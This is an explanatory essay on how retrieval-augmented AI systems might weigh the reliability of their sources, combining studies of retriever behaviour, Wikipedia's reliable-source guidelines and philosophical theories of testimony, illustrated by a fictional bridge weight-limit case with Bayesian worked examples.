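# How Retrieval-Augmented AI Should Weigh Its Sources: Lessons from Wikipedia and the Philosophy of Testimony

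## What a retrieval system does with its sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers a question using documents that a search component fetches, as well as what the model learned in training. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that lies outside its parameters, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. RAG is attractive because training ends on some date, and a model that lacks an answer will often invent one.

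Some of the people who wrote the documents were mistaken, and a few were lying. Whoever builds a retrieval system therefore has to decide how far it should trust the people and institutions behind its documents. If the builder never considers the question, the system will trust them all equally. Philosophers call any statement offered as information, spoken or written, *testimony*, and they have long argued over when it gives a listener reason to believe. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked on a practical version of the same problem for two decades.

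### One question, from index to citation

Suppose a lorry driver asks an assistant for the weight limit on Halvern Bridge. The bridge and the pages about it below are fictional. The true limit is 7.5 tonnes, because the county council lowered it last year after engineers found cracks.

Long before the driver types anything, the system's builders collect documents into an index. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual steps. A loader extracts clean text from each file. A second program cuts the text into chunks of a few hundred words at most, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The loader also keeps the web address, section title and date, and the database stores these with the vector for filtering and citation. The system therefore has the source's identity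 from the beginning, but a plain system treats it as a label and never uses it in a calculation.

Identity can matter even earlier, because site owners decide which crawlers to admit. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared the robots.txt files, which list the crawlers a site disallows, of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Compliance with these files is voluntary, the sites were classified using one organisation's ratings (Media Bias/Fact Check), and the study is mainly about training data. But the crawlers it covers include ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to user requests, and between 40 and 50% of the reputable sites disallow it. A builder who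 doesn't consider reliability may well start with a collection skewed toward unreliable sites.

Then comes the search. The retriever, the component that picks documents, compares the driver's question with every chunk. Older methods match words and newer ones compare vectors, and many systems do both. Either way, as Tang and colleagues put it, the aim is to find "which units score highest against this query". Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, write the whole of a standard system in one line:

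ŷ = G(q, R(q, D))

Here q is the question and D is the collection of documents. The retriever R returns the K documents most similar to q, and the language model G writes the answer ŷ. No term in the formula represents who wrote each document. To account for this, Hwang and colleagues divide D into separate collections, one per source, and draw an answer from each before combining the answers. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, where, and when to stop, so it can also take a source's identity into account when choosing where to search.

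Many systems next pass the shortlist to a reranker, a slower model that improves its order. A builder can easily add a term for the source at this stage. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses a small table of trust scores by type of website, from 0.90 for an encyclopedia down to 0.20 for a forum. Commercial search engines have done something similar for years. Google concedes that its systems often cannot tell from the words or images alone whether a page is wrong, so it relies on "signals", such as the number of good pages that link to the page. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, its systems first select pages for relevance, then use signs of expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness to help rank them.

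An assistant that searches the web through such an engine inherits these judgments, though perhaps only loosely. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) found that, on average, 53% of the websites behind Google's AI Overviews were not among the top ten ordinary results for the same query. A firm that runs a plain retriever over its own files gets none of these judgments.

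The system then adds the selected passages to the prompt, next to the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises builders to remove duplicates, prefer recent or domain-relevant material, and include the source, address and date with each passage. If a builder omits these details, the model receives only the text and has no way to discount a passage based on its publisher.

Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. These could let readers weigh the sources themselves, for example by trusting a figure less when it comes from a forum. The evidence that readers do this is weak. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports a large experiment in which reference links raised people's trust in an AI answer even when the links were wrong or made up. It also cites a 2025 audit of several models with web access, in which between 50% and 90% of statements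 were not fully supported by the cited sources. A Pew analysis from July 2025 found that users also clicked ordinary search results less often when they saw an AI summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% when there was no summary.

### A false page in first place

In this made-up example, the index holds four pages that mention the bridge, and the retriever gives each a similarity score between 0 and 1.

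| Page | Wording | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Truck-route advice site | "Halvern Bridge weight limit: the weight limit on Halvern Bridge is 18 tonnes." | 0.91 |
| Drivers' forum | "Halvern Bridge limit is 18t, just looked it up." | 0.83 |
| Local newspaper | A long report on the cracks, with the new limit of 7.5 tonnes in the sixth paragraph | 0.74 |
| County council | "No vehicle exceeding 7.5 tonnes shall proceed over the River Hal crossing at Mill Lane." | 0.62 |

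If the system uses only the top two results, the driver reads "18 tonnes", with two citations. The council's order ranks last because it contains neither the bridge's common name nor the phrase "weight limit".

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents for 250 questions. One document repeated the name of the thing in question but left out the answer, while the other contained the answer in the middle of unrelated text. Retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Language models given the documents the retrievers preferred did 34% worse than with no documents. The pairs were designed to make retrievers fail, so the failure rate on ordinary files is probably lower. But the retrievers favoured brevity, exact wording and repetition of the name, the same features people use to get a page found.

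Retrievers seem to be poor at telling true text from false when every candidate matches the question about equally well. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested twelve retrievers and rerankers on items that each offered four ways to complete a text, one true and three with a single detail altered. The retrievers typically picked the true one 25 to 35% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The general language models they were built from managed 60 to 70%, so much of a model's knowledge seems to be lost, or at least to become unavailable, when developers train it to score similarity. Wu and colleagues then took one retriever and one reranker and reworded the true completions those two had picked correctly, so that the text resembled the question less. Accuracy on those items dropped to around 30%. The test is hard because the false options differ from the true one by only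 a word or two, but differences that small can matter, as between "18 tonnes" and "7.5 tonnes".

What the model learned in training can still affect the ranking, though not in a way that helps much. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) reports that eight retrievers gave higher scores to passages naming an answer the retriever already rated as likely, even when the passage stated the wrong relation. If 18 tonnes is a common limit for bridges, the page that wrongly gives that figure could rank higher for that reason alone.

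*Source weight* is how much a source's identity affects whether the system fetches its documents, treats them as true or cites them. The council's source weight would have to exceed 0.21 on this scale to bring its order into the top two. Even then, the model would receive one page for each figure and would still have to choose between them, so a weight that affects only the ranking would not determine which figure it uses.

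### Terms for the parts of the problem

A *source* here is whoever is responsible for a document. In the bridge case, the council is the source, its traffic order is the page, and "the limit is 7.5 tonnes" is the claim. Ordinary usage is looser. According to Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors use the word for the work, its creator, the publication and the publisher, all of which can affect reliability. It helps to distinguish the source, the page and the claim because a careful publisher sometimes puts out a bad page, and a page full of errors can contain a true claim. The truck-route site, for example, may be right about the next bridge.

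*Relevance* is how closely a document matches the question, whether or not it is true. *Reliability* is how often a source is right about a given kind of claim in a given period. The council might be almost always right about its own weight limits but fairly bad at forecasting traffic, and the truck-route site might have been excellent until its owner stopped updating it. *Authority* is a source's standing to be believed on a subject. The council has authority on the weight limit because it sets that limit by law. If it neglects its website, it becomes less reliable but keeps its authority. A retired engineer with a blog may be very reliable without having any authority. Links from other sites measure something closer to authority than to reliability. Google justifies using them by reporting that authoritative sites are less likely to publish falsehoods, but that correlation could fail on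 a particular subject.

The *likelihood ratio* expresses a report's reliability as a number. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the council would publish "7.5 tonnes" with probability 0.95 when that is the limit and 0.01 when it is not, the ratio is 95. If the truck-route site is about as likely to print "18 tonnes" whether or not that is the limit, the ratio is close to 1, and the driver learns almost nothing from it.

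The forum post adds nothing either, because its writer had looked the figure up on the truck-route site. Two sources are *independent* on a claim if neither took it from the other and they didn't both take it from a common origin. These two are not independent, even though they appear as separate citations. If the truck-route site later cited the forum thread as confirmation, that would be *circular sourcing*, in which a claim seems to gain support from a source that took it from the place now citing that source.

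Once a system weighs sources, some people will want to shift the weights. In *capture*, an interested group gains control of the people or the process that rates sources. A hauliers' association, for example, might fill the rating panel with its supporters. In *gaming*, a source produces the signals that a rating rule rewards without the reliability they are meant to show. The truck-route site might buy links or make its page look like an official notice. The system needs separate defences against the two, because checking who sits on the panel does not prevent gaming and better signals do little to prevent capture.

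### Wikipedia and the limits of the comparison

Volunteers write and maintain Wikipedia, and their anonymity shapes its rules. The Wikipedia essay *You are not a reliable source* explains that readers cannot check an editor's identity, credentials or facts, so editors cannot rely on their own knowledge to add a statement or to remove one that a reliable source supports. An engineer who measured the cracks in Halvern Bridge herself could not add the measurement until a reputable source published it. Editors who disagree about a fact therefore have to argue about sources.

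Three core content policies hold this arrangement together:

- *Verifiability* requires that readers be able to trace all material to a reliable, published source, and it puts the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores something.
- *No original research* goes further. Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, an editor who finds A in one source and B in another may not write "therefore C" unless a reliable source has already drawn that conclusion.
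- *Neutral point of view* requires articles to represent the significant published views fairly. It includes the rule of *due weight*, by which views appear in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources.

Editors take doubtful cases to a public noticeboard. For a contested source, they may open a *request for comment*, a formal, archived discussion that an uninvolved editor can close by stating the consensus. The *perennial sources list* summarises decisions on sources that editors discuss repeatedly. A few of these are *deprecated sources*, which editors generally prohibit, with narrow exceptions.

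A retrieval system resembles a Wikipedia editor working at a desk. Neither the language model nor the editor can go and read the sign on the bridge, so they have to rely on what others have published and choose between publications that conflict. Both should also cite their sources for the reader.

The comparison with Wikipedia weakens because its rules bar editors from relying on their own knowledge, whereas a model uses its training in every answer. When Kirsten and colleagues ran their queries in September 2025, a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search retrieved an average of 0.4 web pages per question, so many of its answers had no outside source. The two also differ on synthesis. A driver who asks whether a 12-tonne lorry can reach the quarry by noon wants the assistant to combine the weight limit, the map and the timetable, which is more or less what Wikipedia's ban on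 original research forbids editors to do.

Editors can also argue with each other in public for weeks about one newspaper and reopen the matter later, and when they correct an article, every later reader benefits. An assistant answers in seconds, and only one person sees the answer. If the driver discovers the mistake at the bridge, the next driver will probably get the same answer from the same ranking.

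Lack of time affects some of these judgments much more than others. Builders assemble the index in advance, and they could take the time then to rate the council and the truck-route site, publicly if they chose, and have the system look up the ratings when a question arrives. But they cannot decide in advance whether a particular page is out of date or relevant to this driver's question. The system has to make those judgments on the spot, without anyone else reviewing them.

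## When another's word is a reason to believe it

For most of its sources, a retrieval system has the text of a page and perhaps an address and a date, but no history of dealing with whoever wrote it. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether a listener in that position may simply believe a stranger or must first have evidence that the stranger is reliable.

### Hume and Reid

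In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume treated believing a witness as ordinary learning from experience. People find that reports usually match the facts, so they expect the next report to match too. Hume saw no other connection between a report and the fact it describes. He thought nobody would have grounds to trust anybody if experience had not shown that most people remember things reasonably well, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying.

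Trust should therefore match the record. "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence," Hume wrote. A listener should be suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, who are few or of doubtful character, who have an interest in what they affirm, or who hesitate or insist too strongly. A listener should also consider how unfamiliar the claim is. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. The prince was wrong, but in Hume's view he reasoned correctly, because a fact so unlike his experience needed very strong testimony.

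Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, thought listeners could start by trusting others. He saw two complementary dispositions in human nature. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth unless tempted to lie, and Reid thought it so strong that even great liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what other people say.

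His main argument is about children. If trust grew out of experience, it would be weakest in small children and strongest in worldly adults, but the opposite is true. A child who withheld belief until they had evidence could never learn anything from a teacher, or even learn to speak, since that means relying on people to keep using words in the same way.

This shows that people trust by default, but not that they are right to. Reid defended that trust by comparing testimony to the senses. People reasonably trust their eyes until something goes wrong, without first proving that eyesight is reliable, and he thought testimony deserved the same treatment. He agreed with Hume that the character, number and disinterestedness of witnesses can greatly strengthen testimony. They disagreed about how to treat a witness before any such evidence is available.

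### The modern dispute

Philosophers now call Hume's side *reductionism*, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. They call Reid's side *anti-reductionism* or *non-reductionism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require a hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and those reasons cannot rest on more testimony. Anti-reductionists require only that the hearer have no good reason for doubt.

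C. A. J. Coady made the best-known case against reductionism in his 1992 book *Testimony*. A hearer who asks Bill whether Alice usually tells the truth must then find out whether Bill does, and asking Carly raises the same problem. Nobody has time to check in person more than a small fraction of what others have taught them about history or medicine. Coady also made an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* calls "Davidsonian", after the philosopher Donald Davidson. If a community's reports bore no relation to the facts, an outsider could never work out what its words meant, so anyone who understands testimony has some reason to think that much of it is true. Even if this is right, it applies to a language as a whole, and a single source, such as a spam site, can still be wrong on every page in clear English.

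The evidence may be less scarce than Coady supposed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that children first learn language from people talking about things in plain view. The child sees a cat, sees the speaker looking at it, and hears a remark about it. That could be decent evidence that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not press the suggestion hard, and a reader of web pages can seldom see what the writer was looking at.

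In 1993, the American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to derive default trust from reason alone. His Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept whatever someone intelligibly presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016), Graham reconstructs the argument as starting from the premise that an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, since only something that deals with the world and uses reasons can express any content. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), the argument then depends on hearers being entitled by default to rely on both their own understanding of the message and the rationality of its source.

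However, a rational source can have good reasons to lie. Graham accepts Burge's principle but argues that Burge fails to ground it in the nature of reason. People's assertions may instead be mostly true because of contingent facts about human social life. If so, believing them by default is justified only where those facts hold, and they may not hold for a website that earns advertising money whether or not its figures are right.

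Elizabeth Fricker rejects a default presumption of trust, at least for adults, and calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". *Against Gullibility* (Fricker 1994) sets out the argument she opposes. According to that argument, people gain knowledge from testimony, but hearers generally cannot independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy. People could gain this knowledge only if hearers had a right to trust without confirmation, so hearers must have that right.

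Fricker agrees with Coady that nobody could show, without relying on testimony, that testimony in general is reliable. But she argues that a hearer needs only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this matter on this occasion, and that people often have such evidence. Philosophers call her position *local* reductionism.

She also holds that the evidence must show that the speaker is trustworthy about the claim. As a first approximation, this means that if the speaker asserted the claim, it would be true. A hearer has to know this from facts about the speaker, such as character and circumstances, and not from already knowing that the claim is true. A retrieval system could easily break this rule. If it trusts a page on the bridge because the stated limit matches what the model already believed, the page adds no support for that belief. But a site's record of being right about forty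 bridges that someone checked separately is evidence about the forty-first.

Critics usually object that Fricker asks too much. A visitor to a foreign city seems justified in following a passer-by's directions while knowing almost nothing about the passer-by. Small children seem justified in believing their parents. Some philosophers add that, according to psychological research, people are poor at detecting false statements, so the monitoring she recommends may not achieve much.

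Jennifer Lackey argued in 2008 that whether a hearer is justified in believing a speaker depends on both of them. The speaker must be reliable, and the hearer needs only enough reason to make relying on the speaker not irrational. To show that hearers need some reason, she imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It is written in what looks like English and describes how tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no specific reason to doubt the story, but believing it would be absurd, because the finder doesn't know whether aliens write diaries, fiction or jokes, or whether the marks mean what they would in English. Critics suspect that hybrid views like Lackey's face some of the same objections as the views they combine, along with new ones.

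### A website about which nothing is known

Suppose the system finds a single page on the bridge's weight limit, on an unfamiliar domain with no named author, and nothing contradicts it. Reid and Burge would let the system accept the figure unless it had some reason for doubt. Fricker would have it wait until it had some information about the site. Opponents of default trust often use an unknown blogger on an arbitrary website as their example of someone nobody should simply believe. On Lackey's view, whether the system should accept the figure depends partly on whether the site is reliable, which the system cannot observe.

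Fricker's demand seems better in this case. The most persuasive objections to it concern people who cannot gather evidence, such as toddlers and lost tourists, but a builder has time to gather it before any driver asks a question. Defenders of default trust also make an exception when there are reasons to doubt, and anyone who builds a web index knows that it contains spam and copied errors. That exception covers so many unknown sites that the default applies to few of them.

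Too much suspicion is also a problem, because a retired engineer's blog may be the only place that mentions the cracks. Giving speakers less credit than they deserve is a related wrong, which philosophers call epistemic injustice.

The dispute over whether there is a default right to believe what one is told matters much less once two pages disagree. A system might have a default right to believe the council and the same right to believe the truck-route site, but it cannot believe both. Goldman concludes that default principles are then "of no help whatever" and that the hearer has to find out something about each speaker.

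### How far one report should move belief

A standard result in probability, Bayes' rule, gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

If a source asserts a claim with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If the prior odds of the claim were 1 to 1, the source's assertion raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the prior odds were 1 to 99, they become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

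Counting cases makes the second result less surprising. Of 10,000 claims as unlikely as that, 100 are true. The source asserts 90 of those, but it also asserts 990 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 assertions are correct. The source is just as reliable as before, but so many of these claims are false that the tenth it wrongly asserts far outnumber the true claims it asserts.

This calculation puts numbers on the Indian prince's reasoning. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous still. In terms of odds, belief passes 50% only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the event, so at odds of 1 to 99 the ratio must exceed 99. Hume described subtracting the weaker evidence from the stronger, whereas the formula multiplies. But both require stronger testimony for less likely claims, and a source weight that ignores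 the claim cannot make that adjustment.

Weight limits complicate the arithmetic because a source can be wrong in many ways. Suppose eleven limits are equally likely and a source prints the right one 90% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other ten. It would print "7.5 tonnes" with probability 0.9 if that were the limit and 0.01 if it were not. The ratio of 90 turns prior odds of 1 to 10 into odds of 9 to 1, so belief reaches 90% again. In practice, sources tend to make the same errors. If 18 tonnes was the old limit, nearly all careless sites will print it, and a page that gives 18 tonnes deserves much less belief than its publisher's general record suggests.

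The formula also allows partial trust in an unknown site. Suppose half of all unknown sites are like the source above, and the other half assert a claim with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true. An unknown site picked at random then asserts the claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. At even prior odds, its report raises belief to 70%. The report is weak evidence, and its weight comes from evidence about sites of that kind. A strict local reductionist might want evidence about this site in particular. But Fricker's opponents raise the case of strangers in the street, and one reply on the reductionists' behalf is that a hearer may use knowledge of the context even when the speaker is unfamiliar.

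### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman's paper examines how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree when the layperson cannot judge the subject directly. He defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to use it to answer new questions. The layperson wants to find such a person but mostly sees reputations, which people can have without the expertise. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

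A retrieval system can read any arguments a page gives, but they are of limited help because many of their premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether they are true. Goldman allows that when one expert rebuts every point and the other fails to reply, an outsider can take this as an indirect sign that the first knows more, but he warns that polish can be mistaken for expertise. Web pages rarely answer each other point by point, and a language model can produce a polished page about anything, so style is very weak evidence of expertise.

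Goldman shows that experts who merely follow one another add no evidence beyond the first expert's word, so agreement is easy to observe but hard to interpret. He also describes "meta-experts", third parties who vouch for an expert through their judgments or credentials, and a system can observe a fair amount of this. Links from respected sites, journalism ratings and Wikipedia's perennial sources list are all appraisals of a sort. A page may also state that its author is a chartered engineer, but unless the system can look up a register, it has only the page's word for it. In all these cases, someone still has to decide which raters deserve belief.

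Goldman thinks evidence of a source's interests is often among the easiest for an outsider to get. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A retrieval system can sometimes read a funding statement or an ownership page, and it can detect affiliate links. It cannot detect an undisclosed payment, and it will not easily detect a bias that a whole field shares, which Goldman thinks is more serious than financial interests because outsiders have so little chance of noticing it.

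Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople can judge a record even if they couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain to everyone at another. In 2000, few people could have told whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A forecaster who keeps getting such things right must have some special way of knowing, and laypeople can recognise this without learning astronomy.

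Ordinary pages don't include their publisher's track record, so a system that looks only at the retrieved text will miss the most useful of the five. Goldman sees a similar problem for jurors, who can't leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right. But a system's builder could compare 200 bridge limits from the truck-route site with the councils' orders, and do so again next year. The result would be good evidence of how reliable the site is on bridge limits, but poor evidence about its legal advice.

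### When an authority contradicts the model

A retrieval system also has what the model learned in training, which may conflict with a good source. Philosophers have a related dispute about how people should treat an authority's word, where an authority is someone who knows the field and is better placed than they are. Linda Zagzebski argues for *preemption*: when an authority tells me that something is true, that becomes my reason to believe it and replaces whatever other reasons I had. Lackey and others reply that an authority's word is a very strong reason, but one I should weigh together with my others. Otherwise, Lackey argues, a man whose normally reliable pastor tells him that women are inherently inferior would be justified in believing it, since everything he knew to the contrary would no longer count.

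Suppose that on yes-or-no questions at even prior odds, the authority is right 95% of the time and the model 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, weighing both judgments gives odds of 19 × 3/7, or about 8 to 1, in the authority's favour, which is a probability of 89%. Replacing the model's judgment with the authority's leaves the probability at 95%. Both rules side with the authority, but replacement is too confident because the disagreement makes it more likely that the authority is wrong.

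The calculation changes if the authority has already taken the model's reasons into account. Say 18 tonnes was the old limit on Halvern Bridge, and the model learned it from pages written before the cracks appeared. The council knew the old limit when it set the new one, so the model's memory is not independent evidence against the council's order, and the order should almost entirely replace it. This will often be true of facts that change and facts that an institution decides.

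Replacement works badly when an error is introduced between the authority and the system. If the program that extracts text from the council's file drops a decimal point, the passage will read "75 tonnes". A model that set aside everything else it had learned would repeat the error, whereas its general information about small road bridges would have given it a reason to check the original file. So the sensible policy is probably to add the reasons together, but give the model's memory little or no weight when the document is newer and its source would have known what the model learned.

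### Wikipedia as a witness

Philosophers began writing about Wikipedia within a few years of its becoming popular, partly because it fits theories of testimony so badly. Its articles have many authors, most of them anonymous, and the text may change between two readings. Fallis, in *Toward an epistemology of Wikipedia* (2008), judged it by its results. After reviewing concerns about its reliability and several empirical studies, he concluded that it probably serves people seeking knowledge quite well. The journal *Episteme* followed with a special issue, which Fallis introduced and to which Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, contributed. The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's own newspaper, summarised the issue for editors.

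In that issue, Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, objected to any single verdict because articles vary greatly in quality, and readers need to know where Wikipedia is likely to be reliable. He argued that five strategies people use to assess claims from other sources are all harder to use on Wikipedia, at least to some degree. Goldman's list is hard to apply for similar reasons. Readers usually cannot learn an editor's credentials or interests, and the people responsible for an article's good record may have stopped editing it. Brad Wray compared Wikipedia with science and was more doubtful. He argued that scientists stake their reputations on what they publish, whereas a Wikipedia contributor loses nothing when a claim turns out to be false.

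Goodwin observes in *The Authority of Wikipedia* that if trust had to rest on what individual contributors know, nobody should ever believe Wikipedia. She instead bases trust on the contributors' passion for the project and on the design that makes this passion visible. Passion alone seems a weak reason for trust, since people promoting a cause have plenty of it too.

Deborah Tollefsen offers a more useful approach. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2009), she asks whether Wikipedia itself, rather than only its editors, can be a source of testimony, and if so, how to assess its trustworthiness. She had argued in *Group testimony* (2007) that hearers need reasons to believe a group, but can check the group's reliability without checking each member's. A builder can do this for Wikipedia by sampling its articles on a subject and counting the errors. Magnus's point still applies,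 so the error count for chemistry articles should not determine how much weight to give articles on local politicians.

### Does an AI answer count as testimony?

The assistant's answer to the driver raises a similar question. On one theory, the *assurance view*, a person who tells someone something invites their trust and in effect guarantees the claim. To do this, the speaker needs fairly complex intentions about what the listener will recognise. If a language model has no such intentions, then on this view it does not testify and can at most relay the council's words.

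That may make little difference to what the driver should believe. Lackey imagines an eavesdropper who overhears one friend telling another that an ice cream shop is open. The speaker has guaranteed nothing to the eavesdropper, who still seems to have as good a reason as the friend to believe it. Lackey also describes a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from the textbook. Her pupils can learn the facts from her even though she does not believe them. By the same reasoning, an assistant without beliefs could pass on knowledge of the bridge limit, provided it reproduces reliable documents accurately.

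An assistant that combines documents does more than relay them. If it works out from several pages that a 12-tonne lorry cannot reach the quarry by noon, no source has asserted that conclusion. Tollefsen discusses a similar case, a United Nations population report that could contain a conclusion no member of the commission had believed beforehand, because each had worked on a different part. But a commission has staff who can answer for the report. The council's good record gives the driver grounds to trust only the weight limit. The driver has grounds to trust the rest of the answer only if someone has checked how often the assistant combines such documents correctly.

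## How Wikipedia decides that a source is reliable

Under English Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, editors look for independent, published sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. They seldom sample a source's claims and count the errors, though that would be the most direct way to learn how reliable it is. Reputation is closer to authority than to reliability, so its value as evidence of reliability depends largely on how editors establish it.

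### The guideline

*Published* means made available to the public in some form. A library book counts even if no copy is online. *Independent* means that the source has some distance from its subject, so a lorry maker is not an independent source on the merits of its own lorries. This is different from two sources being independent of each other.

Editors judge a source's reputation by signs that an outsider can see. They consider how many people check the facts and scrutinise the writing before publication, and whether the publisher prints corrections. They also consider whether other reliable sources often cite it without comment or often express doubts about it. Much of this is what Goldman called appraisal by third parties. This approach favours established publishers over sources like the retired engineer's blog.

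A source with a good reputation may still be unsuitable for a particular claim. A publisher's website is good evidence that a book exists, because publishers have little to gain from listing books that don't, but it is poor evidence of the book's quality. Wikipedia editors may cite the body of a news story but not its headline, which a copy editor may have written to attract attention. They use opinion columns mainly as evidence of what the columnist thinks.

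The standard also varies with the claim. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, lightweight sources can support mundane, uncontroversial claims, while claims about medicine and living people typically need the weightiest ones. Wikipedia's policy also requires exceptional sources for exceptional claims. A short calculation shows how the stakes and the unlikeliness of a claim combine. Suppose that printing a false claim does H times as much harm as printing a true one does good. Printing it is worthwhile only if the odds that it is true are greater than H, so the source must satisfy:

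likelihood ratio > H / prior odds

If H is 9 and the prior odds are even, the source needs a ratio above 9. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, it needs a ratio above 90. For an accusation against a named person, H might be 99, and at the same prior odds the source would need a ratio above 990. This explains why editors might accept a newspaper for a football score and reject it for an allegation of fraud, even though they don't do any such calculation.

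### Primary, secondary and self-published sources

A *primary* source is original material, such as a traffic order or a paper reporting its authors' own experiment. The guideline also puts breaking news in this category. A *secondary* source, such as a review article or a history, discusses information that first appeared elsewhere. Editors are supposed to base articles mainly on secondary sources. They may take specific facts from primary sources but may not interpret those sources.

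The council's order on Halvern Bridge is a primary source, and a later newspaper feature on the new limit is a secondary one. An editor could cite the order for "7.5 tonnes", but the guideline favours the feature if it gives the same figure. For the lorry driver this seems backwards, because the newspaper can at best copy the number correctly. The preference makes more sense for a question such as why the cracks appeared, because answering it requires interpreting several documents, and readers can't check whether an anonymous editor is competent to do that. A retrieval system that always ranked secondary sources higher would push down the best page on the weight limit.

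*Self-published* sources include personal websites, blogs and forum posts. Anyone can set one up and claim to be an expert, so editors reject most of them. They make an exception for an established expert whose earlier work in the field has appeared in reliable, independent publications. The engineer's blog would qualify if she had written about bridges for an engineering journal. Editors treat preprints (research papers that haven't yet been peer-reviewed) much like blogs. They also refuse to cite Wikipedia as a source for its own articles.

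Editors can sometimes use even a poor source for information about itself. The claim must not be exceptional or unduly self-serving, and it must not concern other people or unrelated events. The material must be authentic beyond reasonable doubt, and the article must not rest mainly on such sources. Editors could cite the truck-route site for the year it was founded, but not for its claim to be the most accurate in Britain. These conditions roughly limit such use to cases where the publisher knows the answer and has little reason to lie.

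The rules are stricter for medicine. The ideal sources are systematic reviews in reputable journals, standard textbooks and guidelines from recognised expert bodies, and editors generally prefer newer ones. They avoid basing a medical claim on a single study, because later studies often fail to confirm its findings. A source that is reliable enough for general news may not be reliable enough for medical claims. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/2* rates CBS News as generally reliable but records some editors' concern that its superficial television coverage might not meet the medical standard.

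Wikipedia's rules on living people differ mainly in how fast editors must act. Editors must remove poorly sourced or unsourced contentious material immediately, without waiting for a discussion, whether it is flattering or damaging. They may not use a self-published source about a living person other than its author, even if the author is an expert. Following these rules means deleting some true statements, which editors accept because a false one can harm someone.

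### From a dispute to a rating

Suppose an editor adds "18 tonnes" to an article on Halvern Bridge, citing the truck-route site, and another editor removes it. They argue on the article's talk page. If they cannot agree, either can take the question to the reliable sources noticeboard, where other editors give their views on the source. Editors should search the noticeboard's archives first, since somebody may have already asked the same question.

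If the dispute keeps returning or affects many articles, an editor can open a request for comment. Deprecation always requires one. Participants present evidence, such as retractions or invented quotations, and say how they think Wikipedia should treat the source. According to Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard, any uninvolved editor, not just an administrator, may close most discussions if they are prepared to discuss and justify their reasoning. The closer considers how the arguments fit Wikipedia's policies as well as how many people made them.

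Editors then summarise the result on the perennial sources list. To list a source, they usually require either an uninterrupted request for comment on the noticeboard or at least two significant discussions. A noticeboard discussion with the source's name in its heading can count as significant even if only two editors commented on its reliability, so a rating can rest on very few opinions. In *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*, from the list's talk page, one editor complained about entries based on poorly attended discussions and about others that nobody had discussed for more than ten years. The editor also thought the list had become too long to use easily, partly because it includes outlets such as the BBC whose reliability nobody seriously disputes.

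Software enforces some decisions. If an editor tries to cite a deprecated source, a filter may display a warning. The editor can dismiss the warning, but the filter tags the edit so that others can find it. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, the software may also automatically reverse such edits by people who have not logged in. If a site is on the spam blacklist, the software will not save a link to it unless editors have made an exception for that link.

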